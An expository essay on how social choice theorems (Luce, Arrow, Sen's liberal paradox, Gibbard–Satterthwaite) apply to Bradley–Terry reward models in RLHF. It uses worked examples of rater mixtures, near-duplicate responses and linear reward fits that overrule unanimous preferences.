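A Bradley–Terry reward model can satisfy Luce's axiom and still violate Arrow's condition, because Luce's axiom is about changing the menu while the rewards stay fixed, and Arrow's condition is about how the rewards depend on the raters. For the hundred raters who ranked blue, red and green for a front door, the model fitted to profile 1 predicts that raters choose red over blue at odds of about 1.7 to 1, whether or not green is on the menu, as Luce's axiom requires. The model fitted to profile 2 predicts odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of blue, again with or without green.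 But no rater changed their mind about red against blue between the two profiles, so the reversal violates Arrow's condition.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction in an appendix, because its claim that RLHF violates IIA seems to contradict Xu and colleagues.

Adding or removing a response doesn't change how a trained reward model orders the others, because their rewards stay the same. But the order can change if raters compare a different set of responses and the developer fits a new reward model.

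Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated the second case with five imaginary people choosing a favorite color. Three rank the colors blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. If the only options are red and blue, blue wins by three to two. If green is added, red has the highest Borda score, as in profile 1. For each set of colors, the researchers generated 2,048 random pairwise comparisons, fitted a reward model, and trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. The trained model almost never answered red when green was left out and almost always did when green was included.

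They present this as a test of independence, which they define as Arrow does, but it tests stability when an option is added, because the five people's opinions are the same in both cases and only the list of colors differs. The experiment also shows that collecting pairs instead of lists prevents the vote-splitting in the Oppenheimer experiment but doesn't solve every problem with third options. A model trained with a form of Nash learning from human feedback answered blue in both cases, as expected.

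### Mixing raters who obey Luce's axiom

A population can violate Luce's axiom even if every rater in it obeys the axiom. Xu and colleagues wrongly say that "soft choice models", in which each type of rater follows the list formula with their own rewards, satisfy IIA. These models satisfy it when there is only one type of rater, but generally not when there are several.

Suppose half of the raters are nine times as likely to choose dog as cat, and nine times as likely to choose dog as feline. The other half are nine times as likely to choose cat as dog, and equally likely to choose cat or feline. Each rater keeps these ratios on every menu.

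| Menu | Rater type | Dog | Cat | Feline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | dog lovers | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Dog, cat | cat lovers | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
| Dog, cat | everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| All three | dog lovers | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| All three | cat lovers | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| All three | everyone | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The ratio of dog to cat in the whole population rises from 1 to about 1.5 because feline takes most of its votes from cat lovers, who had supplied most of cat's votes. If the raters had stronger preferences, the shares of dog, cat and feline would approach 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the example Xu and colleagues use to show a violation. So disagreement between raters is enough to break the assumption behind the reward model, even if the assumption describes each rater perfectly.

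Pairwise comparisons can't always reveal such a mixture. In this population, raters split evenly on dog against cat, dog against feline, and cat against feline. A population in which everyone chooses at random would produce the same data. Asking raters for the best of the three words distinguishes the two populations, because random choosers would pick each word a third of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that when raters differ, pairwise choices can't identify the underlying mix of preferences, and developers need rankings of at least three responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in its model, best-of-three choices are enough to learn which responses the same people tend to like. So the lists that mislead the standard fit also contain information that pairs lack.

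### Training on lists

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could turn each choice from a list into several pairwise choices. This works only if raters rank the whole list. If they name just a favorite, the obvious conversion counts it as beating every other response on the list. In the 60/40 example, each majority answer beats the minority's answer in 30% of lists and loses to it in 40%, so the fitted score for the minority's answer is higher by ln(4/3), as before. A rater who picks one majority answer would also have preferred the other one to the minority's answer, but the data don't include this preference. With full rankings, each majority answer beats the minority's by 60 to 40. InstructGPT avoided the problem because its raters gave full rankings, which OpenAI converted to pairs.

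Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, argue that such conversions can distort preferences and discard information. Their method trains a language model directly on a rater's favorite response from a list, or on the rater's top few in order. They tried two models of how raters choose and tested the method on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It consistently beat competing methods, including on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. So training on lists can work well in practice, at least when the goal is a higher average benchmark score.

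But neither version would fix the 60/40 example. The first uses Luce's formula. The second assumes that raters' rankings scatter around one central ranking, and its loss roughly counts how many responses on the list the model ranks above the rater's favorite. With choice shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, that count averages 0.9 if the minority's answer comes first and 1.1 if it comes last, so training still puts the minority's answer first. The second version doesn't obey Luce's axiom, but it still uses only one ranking to describe two groups of raters.

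### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Near-duplicates can also change the result when raters judge only pairs. Suppose 70 raters rank front-door colors blue, red, green and 30 rank them red, green, blue. Blue's Borda score is 0.7 and red's is 0.65, so blue gets the highest reward. The language model then writes a second response recommending green in slightly different words. Blue still beats every other response with 70% of raters, but red now beats two responses unanimously. Red's score rises to 0.77 and it gets the highest reward, though the raters have revealed nothing new about what they want.

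In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a requirement that rules this out. Adding a response close enough to an existing one should barely change any existing reward, and the two should get nearly the same reward. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit violates this requirement, then propose a weighted fit that satisfies it. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-duplicates split one region, so in the door example the two green responses together would count about as much as the single one did, and blue would stay first.

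They tried both fits on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the responses and simulated three types of rater, who weighted food, art and romance differently. Under the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but after they added near-duplicates, descriptions about art did. The weighted fit gave about the same rewards both times. They built this example to show the problem and say it is not evidence of how common the problem is.

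The weighted fit also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but does have to decide when two responses count as close. Nash learning doesn't remove this difficulty either, because near-copies can change its ideal result however close they are, even though exact copies don't affect it.

The best measurements of near-copies come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million of its votes, treating each model as a candidate with one Bradley–Terry score. When two versions of the same model competed, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied, so a predicted 70% win rate would be about 76%. They attribute this to people judging similar options on the few details in which they differ. The distortion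 hardly affected the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models.

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so the researchers tested Luce's axiom separately, with four AI judges choosing among three answers. When the third answer came from a close relative of the first answer's model, instead of an unrelated one, the odds of choosing the second answer over the first rose by about 10%. A perfect duplicate, as in the dog and cat example, would have doubled them. Even this small effect may come partly from pooling prompts, because related models tend to do well on the same prompts, and mixing prompts can break Luce's axiom just as mixing raters can. Within single prompts, the effect was clear for only two of the four judges.

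It is unclear how much of this carries over to reward models, which score individual responses. Two responses sampled from one language model are often near-copies, so their rewards could be too close together. Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect in human comparisons of summaries. Votes between two summaries by the same model were about 1.17 times as decisive as the fit implied, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone.

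## When a reward model overrules unanimous raters

Arrow's theorem doesn't force a reward model to violate unanimity, and a Bradley–Terry model that fits a separate score for each response respects it. But real reward models compute every score from the same parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that this alone can make a fitted model give one response a higher reward even when every rater prefers the other. They point out that every standard voting rule respects unanimity.

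### Rewards as weighted sums

Ge and colleagues study the simplest kind of shared parameters. Each response has a fixed list of numbers, called features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + w_d x_d(a)

In the linear model, training sets only the weights w. A reward model fits this description if the developer trains only its final layer. Many developers also train the earlier layers, so the linear model is a simplified special case.

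A weighted sum of features can't produce every ranking. If the only feature is length, and three responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, the model can rank them from shortest to longest or the reverse, but it can't put the middle one first. Ge and colleagues rule this out as the cause of the failure by assuming that each rater's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features, which limits how raters can disagree. They also assume that every rater ranks every response.

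Their theorem covers any training method that sums a penalty ℓ(z) over all the raters' judgments, where z is the reward of the rejected response minus the reward of the preferred one. The penalty must be lower at some z than at zero, and it must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley–Terry loss, ln(1 + e^z), meets these conditions. For every such penalty, there are responses and raters for which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference.

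The proof uses six responses. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note that the proof contains an incorrect set of weights. Increasing the weight on the second feature for one group of raters corrects the proof, so the theorem still holds.

### Four responses and three raters

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four responses are enough. This example adapts the paper's construction. Suppose the features measure detail and warmth. Raters 1 and 2 like both and give warmth twice the weight of detail. Rater 3 dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth.

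| Response | Detail | Warmth | Raters 1 and 2 (detail + 2 × warmth) | Rater 3 (−detail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 7 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 0.99 | 1.01 | 3.01 | −0.99 |

With D left out for now, raters 1 and 2 rank the rest A, B, C, and rater 3 ranks them C, B, A, so every pair splits two to one. The best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced, about 0.47 apart. The detail scores are evenly spaced too, so a weight of about 0.47 on detail and zero on warmth gives exactly these rewards, even though two of the three raters care more about warmth than about detail.

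A fourth option, D, is slightly less detailed than C and slightly warmer, and all three raters prefer D to C. The reward model that best fits all six pairs has weights of about 0.33 on detail and 0.21 on warmth. Compared with C, D loses 0.0033 on detail and gains only 0.0021 on warmth, so C gets the higher reward.

The reason lies in the conditions that the best fit has to meet. For each feature x, with p again the actual share of raters who prefer a to b and q the predicted share, the best weights satisfy

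Σ [p(a, b) − q(a, b)] × [x(a) − x(b)] = 0, summed over all pairs.

A fit with free scores meets one such condition for every response, so its rewards follow the Borda scores. The linear fit meets only one for every feature, which here means two conditions for four responses. Each pair influences the weights in proportion to its prediction error times its difference in features. For the unanimous pair, D against C, the error is about 0.5, but the features differ by only 0.01, so the product is about 0.005. For A against B, the error is only about 0.085, but detail differs by 1, so this pair pulls the detail weight upward about 17 times as hard as the unanimous pair pulls it downward.

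Disagreement among the raters keeps the weights small. If all three had the same ranking, training could keep increasing the weights until the model ordered every pair correctly with near certainty. When raters disagree, large weights make the model very confident about disputed pairs, which increases the penalty for the dissenting verdicts. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a finite budget, with common comparisons and large feature differences having the most influence on how it is divided. They also show that an explicit cap on the size of the weights can make the model reverse a preference even when there is only one rater.

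The reversal in this example is tiny, since the reward model predicts that 49.97% of raters would choose D over C. It can be much larger when some pairs appear more often than others. Suppose D instead has a detail of 0.5 and a warmth of 1.5, so all three raters still prefer it to C. Suppose also that the dataset compares D only with C, and contains each of the other three pairs 100 times as often as this one. The best weights are then about 0.45 and 0.035, and D's reward is 0.21 below C's. The reward model predicts that 45% of raters would choose D, although all of them do. If the language model initially writes C and D equally often, ideal training with β at 5 makes C about 2.8 times as likely as D.

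The reversal doesn't require literal unanimity, which Hollender and Kraiczy concede becomes rare as the number of raters grows. If one rater in a hundred preferred C, the pair would pull the weights toward warmth slightly less, and C would still score higher. Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the theorem to training on written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, by treating each principle as a voter. When there are only a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they will often all favor the same response.

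### Linear rules that keep unanimity

Any one rater's weights respect unanimity in this setting. So does the average of all the raters' weights, because if every rater's weighted sum favors D over C, the average favors D as well. In the example, the average is 1/3 on detail and 4/3 on warmth. But to average the weights, a developer would have to estimate each rater's weights separately and put them on a common scale.

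Ge and colleagues propose a rule that needs only rankings, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the collective ranking from the top. The candidates for each place are the responses that some set of weights could put there without changing the places already filled or reversing any unanimous preference. The candidate that wins the most majority contests gets the place. In the example this gives A, B, D, C. The rule also reproduces the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form a ranking that the model can represent, which the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't always do. To apply the rule, a developer must know which pairs are unanimous, and can't learn this from a dataset with one verdict per pair.

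Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair sometimes violates unanimity. Their proof uses nine responses with four features each. Eight extreme responses each have 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, and a moderate response has 0.2 on all four. A majority prefers the moderate response to each of the others, but the rule has to rank some extreme response above it, because the moderate response's reward is at most 0.8 times the largest absolute weight and one extreme response's reward always equals that weight. Whichever extreme response the rule ranks higher, some set of rater rankings produces the same majorities even though every rater prefers the moderate response to it.

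The Kemeny rule, which minimises the number of contradicted judgments, always respects unanimity when any ranking is possible, but it can fail to when only linear rankings are allowed. In a counterexample with six raters, their preferences imply a cycle of seven conditions on the weights, so the rule must break one. It breaks the unanimous condition, which affects a single pair of responses, because doing so contradicts only six judgments. Five of the six raters support each of the other conditions, but each affects three pairs, so breaking one would add a net twelve contradictions.

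### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible model doesn't solve the problem if the developer fixes the model first and the responses can be anything, even though such a model comes closer to giving every response its own score. Their first result covers rewards that are polynomials in the features. For any fixed degree k, they construct k(k + 1) + 2 responses on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference, with only two features and three raters. That is 4 responses for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10.

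The construction starts with two of the responses at the same point and computes the best possible rewards. It then places the other responses so that a linear reward matches those rewards perfectly and no other polynomial of the permitted degree does. Next, it moves one of the two identical responses slightly, in a direction that every rater likes but that lowers the linear reward. If the move is small enough, the best fit hardly changes, so the response that everyone prefers gets the lower reward.

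Their second result covers small neural networks with one hidden layer. For every width of at least two, the same failure can occur at some finite limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A large model fitted to relatively few responses may be flexible enough to avoid the failure on those responses.

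Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that richer features also have a drawback. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows the true share of raters on each side of every pair, and they divide the gap exactly into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the features don't distinguish certain responses. The agreement cost arises when no single score per response can match the shares that remain. Finer features reduce the embedding loss, but they can reveal Condorcet cycles and so increase the agreement cost. Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate number of features can be best.

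The split is correct, but the conclusion needs a further restriction. If the finer features include all the information in the coarser ones, and the final layer can be any function, the finer model can reproduce every reward that the coarser one can, so its best fit to the same data can't be worse. The paper's example is a two-to-one cycle like the one among the necklace responses. The best fit predicts an even split on every pair whether the features separate all three responses or merge two of them, so the total loss is identical and only how it divides between the two parts changes. In the experiments on jokes, sushi preferences and chatbot answers, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, which may reflect limits on the rewards or an imperfect fit.

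Cycles and lost unanimity are separate problems. The majorities in the four-response example form no cycle, and features that let the reward model score each response independently would put D back above C. Dong and colleagues show that training the features together with the reward doesn't guarantee a good balance, which matters for both problems. They model repeated rounds in which the language model also shifts toward high-scoring responses, and prove that neither the information lost by the features nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next.

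### Changing the comparisons

A developer can also keep the linear model and the usual loss but change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two raters have different preferences, the best linear fit respects unanimity. This holds for every possible pair of responses, including pairs no rater has judged.

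The proof relies on symmetry. Because the data is spread so evenly, the loss from one rater's judgments depends only on the size of the fitted weights and their angle to that rater's weights. If the fit reversed a unanimous preference, turning the fitted weights toward the direction everyone prefers, without changing their size, could reduce their angle to every rater's weights. That would lower the loss for every rater, so the original fit can't have been the best one.

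The developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference in features before computing the loss. Spreading the directions evenly is much harder, because real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and language models produce some kinds of variation far more often than others. Both conditions matter, and Hollender and Kraiczy give a case where the directions are evenly spread but unanimity still fails because lengths vary with direction. Their theorem also assumes a continuous distribution of comparisons, and they leave open how many real comparisons a developer would need.

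### Evidence from real rankings

The theorems show that the failure can happen, but not how often. Nasipuri and colleagues measured its frequency on a small scale, using data from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 of these groups, turned each statement into 768 features with a small text encoder, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model. The model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs, and 8.34% when they compressed the features to 150.

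With 768 features, another set of linear weights reversed only 0.44% of the unanimous pairs, so a shortage of features can't explain most of the reversals there. Nasipuri and colleagues found those weights by first allowing each response a small correction to its reward, chosen so that the corrected rewards respect unanimity. They then dropped the corrections, which don't exist for new responses, and kept the weights. This method isn't a reliable fix, because with 150 to 500 features it reversed more unanimous pairs than the Bradley–Terry fit did.

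These percentages provide little evidence about commercial reward models. The researchers capped every weight at 1 and stopped the Bradley–Terry optimisation after at most 100 steps, and either choice could have caused some of the reversals. They counted reversals among the same comparisons they used to fit the model. Agreement among five people is also a weak sign of consensus, because five people choosing at random would all agree on one pair in 16.

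Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical, and neither they nor the three 2026 papers test a reward model of the size that AI companies deploy. A developer could run such a test with a dataset such as MultiPref, which has four raters for every pair, by counting how often a trained reward model reverses the raters' unanimous choices. The developer would still have to separate this failure from ordinary prediction errors, for instance by checking whether the reversals remain on the training pairs after training has converged.

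## Sen's liberal paradox and a chatbot's answer about a political party

Respecting unanimity can conflict with letting people decide their own affairs, such as the color of their own walls, so a reward model that overrules unanimous raters may not simply have gone wrong. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule that covers every preference profile can both respect unanimity and give each of two people the final say over one pair of options. Mishra's claim that no model can be aligned with everyone relies on this theorem.

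### One book and two readers

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude thinks nobody should read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

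Suppose each has the final say over whether they themselves read the book. Prude prefers nobody reading to Prude reading, so the rule can't choose "Prude reads". Lewd prefers Lewd reading to nobody reading, so it can't choose "nobody reads" either. Both prefer "Prude reads" to the remaining option, "Lewd reads", so unanimity rules that out too, and the rule has no option left to choose.

The general proof constructs a profile like this for any two pairs. Suppose the first person has the final say over x and y, and the second over z and w. Let the first rank the options w, x, y, z and the second y, z, w, x, and let everyone else also rank w above x and y above z. The first person's say rules out y, and the second person's rules out w. Everyone prefers w to x and y to z, so unanimity rules out x and z. If the two pairs share an option, three options are enough, as with the book. If both people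 have the final say over the same pair, they only have to disagree about it.

Unlike Arrow's proof, this one uses neither independence nor a transitive ranking. But it assumes that a person's say over two options holds regardless of which other options are available. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, point out that this is a substantial assumption. If Prude's say applied only when "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" were the only two options, it would not limit a choice among three, and the contradiction would disappear.

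### Mishra's three answers

Mishra replaces the three outcomes with three answers that a chatbot could give about a political party, X:

- Answer 1: X is fascist.
- Answer 2: X is not fascist.
- Answer 3: X has a complicated agenda that doesn't fit either description.

Rater A strongly opposes X but would rather stay neutral than reveal this, and ranks the answers 3, 1, 2. Rater B is happy to take a side and ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values require 3 to beat 1 and 2 to beat 3, and that these requirements conflict with unanimity.

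There is no inconsistency here. A decides between answers 1 and 3, which rules out 1, and B decides between 2 and 3, which rules out 3. Answer 2 remains, and since it is B's favorite, the two raters can't both prefer something else. (The text gives B the decision between 1 and 3, apparently by mistake, but B also prefers 3 to 1, so the result is the same.) Mishra adds that following only one rater would violate unanimity, but choosing a rater's favorite answer never violates it.

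The error is in B's ranking. A's ranking matches Prude's if answer 3 stands for nobody reading the book, answer 1 for Prude reading it and answer 2 for Lewd reading it. To match Lewd's ranking, B has to rank the answers 1, 2, 3. A's say then rules out answer 1, B's say rules out answer 3, and answer 2 is ruled out because both raters prefer answer 1 to it. B could have this ranking if B agrees with A about the party but dislikes evasion so much that even a wrong verdict seems better than none. The error can also be fixed by keeping the original rankings and giving A the say over answers 1 and 2. A then rules out answer 2, B rules out answer 3, and answer 1 is ruled out because both raters prefer answer 3 to it.

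So Sen's theorem applies to chatbot answers, but a contradiction requires particular preferences. Two raters can rank three answers, without ties, in 36 combinations. If A decides between 1 and 3 and B decides between 2 and 3, the only combinations that rule out every answer are the repaired one and the one in which both raters reverse their rankings. Mishra concludes that any model built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but Sen's theorem doesn't imply this. It shows that every rule fails for some profile, and the people whose judgments a developer collects may not have such a profile.

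A Bradley–Terry fit with free scores respects unanimity, so it has to override somebody's final say. In the repaired example, the Borda scores are 0.75 for answer 1, 0.5 for answer 3 and 0.25 for answer 2. Answer 1 gets the highest reward, even though A has the final say between 1 and 3 and prefers 3.

Even without Sen's theorem, the standard fit couldn't give any rater the final say over a pair. It treats raters alike, so it produces the same rewards if A and B exchange rankings. If A had the final say over a pair, B would have it too, which is impossible when they disagree. A developer who wants to protect personal choices therefore has to add something to the fit, such as data on which choices belong to which person.

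### What could be personal about a model's output?

In the book example, Prude's two options differ only in whether Prude reads, which is arguably Prude's own business. But in the chatbot example, if the developer trains one model to give everyone the same answer, whether that model calls party X "not fascist" or "complicated" is no more B's business than anyone else's. The economic theory paper *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) makes the general point that Sen's condition is sensible when the options specify personal matters, such as the color of someone's wallpaper, and inappropriate when they don't.

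In the repaired example, dropping unanimity and keeping each rater's final say leaves answer 2. The model would then tell everyone that X is not fascist, although both raters would rather it said the opposite. When everyone gets the same answer, it seems more reasonable to give up the raters' supposed rights to a final say than to give up unanimity.

Mishra's other examples are closer to personal matters. One is a student who doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist when using a chatbot in class. This is plausibly a personal matter if it concerns only what the model writes to that student, but a demand about what the model writes to everybody is a proposal for a common rule, in which other people have an equal interest.

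Raters also differ from Prude and Lewd in that they usually judge responses to other people's prompts. The raters who compared the two necklace responses weren't buying a necklace, so giving one of them the final say over that pair would give that rater authority over what somebody else reads. That is nearly the opposite of what Sen's condition is meant to protect. The claim to a personal sphere belongs to the user who wrote the prompt, and that user may never have rated anything.

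### Separate answers for separate users

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) suggests giving each person in the model a separate world that other people's actions don't change. It notes that the people in Sen's book example aren't independent in this way, because there is only one copy and at most one of the two people can read it. A single answer shared by all users has the same problem, but a chatbot can also give different users different answers.

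The options are then pairs of answers, one for A and one for B. If each user cares only about their own answer, the conflict disappears. With the repaired rankings, A gets answer 3 and B gets answer 1. These are their favorites, so they can't both prefer another pair. Giving each user their favorite works for any number of users and any rankings of their own answers.

The paradox returns when people care what others are told. Suppose the model can give each user either the blunt answer that X is fascist or the neutral one. A wants a neutral answer, but cares even more that B, whom A considers a hothead, gets a neutral one. B wants a blunt answer, but cares even more that A, whom B considers complacent, gets a blunt one.

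| | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | both neutral | both blunt |
| Second | A blunt, B neutral | A blunt, B neutral |
| Third | A neutral, B blunt | A neutral, B blunt |
| Worst | both blunt | both neutral |

If A and B each decide their own answer, A gets the neutral one and B the blunt one. But both would prefer that A get the blunt one and B the neutral one, so unanimity rules out "A neutral, B blunt", and their rights rule out the other three combinations. The conflict arises because each cares more about the other's answer than about their own. If each cared more about their own, "A neutral, B blunt" would be the second choice of both, and they wouldn't both prefer any other combination to it.

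Rights over one's own answer can conflict even without the unanimity condition. Suppose A wants the same answer as B, while B wants a different answer from A. Whichever answers they get, one of them would rather switch and so has the right to rule out that combination. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, credits Farrell and Allan Gibbard with the general result that rights are compatible for every preference profile only if the protected pairs can't be linked into a loop involving more than one person's rights. Gibbard also considered a more limited right that applies only to unconditional preferences. It wouldn't cover A's wish to match B, which depends on B's answer.

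Under a stricter definition, a choice is a personal matter only if everyone else is equally well off whichever option is chosen. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a rule can let people decide such matters for themselves and still satisfy a form of unanimity. One such rule is to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. When only one person's utility changes, the sum moves in the direction that person prefers.

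Many chatbot answers, such as advice on a necklace, probably come close to meeting this definition. Others don't, even if only one person sees them. Instructions for making a weapon can harm people who never read them, and voters have some stake in what a chatbot tells other voters. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes personalized systems that stay within universal standards. Those standards would apply to everyone, so choosing them is still a collective decision.

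### Rights as permitted actions

Some philosophers and economists reply that Sen's condition misdescribes rights. Robert Nozick, in a passage Mezzetti quotes, holds that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights as they choose, and that any collective choice is made within those limits. On this view, a right is a permission to act, and no rule has to infer from people's rankings how they would have used it.

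Later writers made this idea precise with game forms, which list the actions open to each person and the outcome of each combination of actions. Pattanaik and Xu describe an example with two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first would most like both to wear white, and prefers any matching pair to any mismatch. The second would most like to wear blue while the first wears white, and prefers any mismatch to any match. Neither knows what the other wants, and both choose cautiously, avoiding the shirt that could lead to their worst outcome, so both end up in white. The second person would rather have worn blue, so if Sen's condition protects that pair of outcomes, it implies a violation of that person's rights, even though nobody interfered with either person's choice.

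Game forms have limits too. An employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not because of the worker's religion. Pattanaik and Xu argue that a list of permitted actions can't capture this right without referring to the employer's motives.

Sen (1999), a Nobel lecture, accepts part of the criticism. Sen distinguishes two aspects of liberty: being able to achieve what we would choose in our private lives, and being in charge of the choice ourselves. Sen agrees that social choice theory's focus on achievement was not enough, but thinks that looking only at who makes the choice is also too narrow and doesn't remove the conflict. In the example with the hothead, letting each user choose freely still produces a combination that both like less than another.

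This reply is the easiest to apply to a chatbot. A developer can let users choose between blunt and neutral answers, and use the raters' pooled judgments for behavior that is the same for all users. The reward model then doesn't have to encode who has the final say over what. A system can still satisfy one of Sen's two aspects without the other. One that guesses a user's wishes from past conversations may give the answer the user would have chosen without offering the choice. A setting that the model often ignores does offer the choice, but users often don't get the answer they chose.

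### Rights that people can waive

Gibbard's best-known reply keeps the final say but lets people give it up. Prude has the right to refuse the book, but Lewd would then use the right to read it, and Prude would rather read the book than let that happen. Prude therefore has reason to waive the right to refuse, perhaps by agreeing to read the book if Lewd doesn't. The rule can then choose "Prude reads", which both prefer to "Lewd reads". Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes this as a system of alienable rights that is consistent with unanimity and covers every profile.

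In the repaired chatbot example, A would waive the right to decide between answers 1 and 3, because insisting on answer 3 would let B's right lead to answer 2, which A likes least. The result is answer 1, which the Bradley–Terry fit also ranks first. But the fit has no data on who holds which right, so it would give answer 1 the highest reward even if A had a right that it made no sense to waive.

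*The Distribution of Rights in Society* observes that Gibbard's proposal, a related one by the economist Julian Blau, and its own all reconcile rights with unanimity by weakening the notion of a right. With separate answers, an agreement between A and B would also be hard to enforce. If they agreed that A would take the blunt answer and B the neutral one, each would gain by quietly asking the chatbot for the other kind, and enforcing the agreement would mean monitoring their private conversations.

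### Preferences that shouldn't count

Sen preferred to limit unanimity. The shared preference for "Prude reads" comes from two people's wishes about each other's reading, and Sen doubted that such wishes should always decide the matter. In a proposal from 1976, which Suzumura reconstructs, people can have a preference without wanting it to count in the collective choice. A person is liberal, in Sen's sense, if they want a preference of theirs to count only if it is compatible with everyone's preferences about their own protected matters.

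Suppose Lewd is liberal. The two protected preferences put "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Lewd's wish to see Prude read the book conflicts with this order, so Lewd doesn't ask for it to count. The unanimous preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads" then no longer counts, and Lewd gets the book. Sen proved that one liberal person is enough to avoid the paradox in any society, provided that the rights don't conflict with each other. One person is enough because a unanimous preference needs everybody's support.

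To use this proposal in RLHF, a developer would have to separate what raters want for themselves from what they want other people to be told. If a rater prefers the blunt answer about party X, the usual comparison record doesn't show whether the rater finds it more accurate, would like to receive it, or wants other people to hear it. Asking separate questions would help, but holding back meddlesome preferences also requires knowing what each user wants in their own protected sphere. Suzumura imagines a well-informed umpire who works this out for people who want to be liberal but don't know how. The developer would have to take on that role and also decide which matters are protected.

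A different remedy is to ask raters how strongly they feel, but Sen doesn't think this resolves the paradox. People have a claim over their private lives because those lives are theirs, not because they care more than their neighbors do. Suzumura partly disagrees, and proves that comparing people's welfare can reconcile rights with unanimity if concern for the worst-off person limits when people may exercise their rights. This again weakens the rights, since a person could lose their say over a private matter because somebody else is worse off.

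Sen's later view is that each principle should give way to the other in some cases, depending partly on the priorities people endorse. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit have proposed one order of priority for AI: follow widely shared preferences, and fall back on fundamental rights where people disagree. aashishreddy, in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, objects that Sen's theorem limits this approach. But the theorem shows only that the two principles can't both be absolute, and a fixed order of priority doesn't require them to be. In the repaired example, unanimity would first remove answer 2, and A would then use their say to select answer 3 over answer 1. B would lose the say over answers 2 and 3, but only because both raters preferred answer 1 to answer 2.

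## One strategic rater: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Every result so far assumes that raters report their judgments truthfully. But a rater who cares how the trained model behaves may get a model they prefer by misreporting. An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain this way. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three responses can win, every strategyproof rule that chooses one response without using chance is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, one fixed rater always gets their favorite among the possible winners.

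With two possible winners, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the response you like less can only help it win. With three or more, a rater can gain by lying about responses that have no chance of winning. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives an example for the Borda count, which ranks responses the same way as a Bradley–Terry fit with free scores. Rater 1 ranks four responses a, b, c, d. Rater 2's true ranking is c, a, d, b, but rater 2 considers submitting c, d, b, a.

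| Borda score | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 2 is honest | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Rater 2 lies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The lie doesn't raise c's score at all. It works by dragging down a, the only serious competitor, so that rater 2's favorite wins.

### The link to Arrow's theorem

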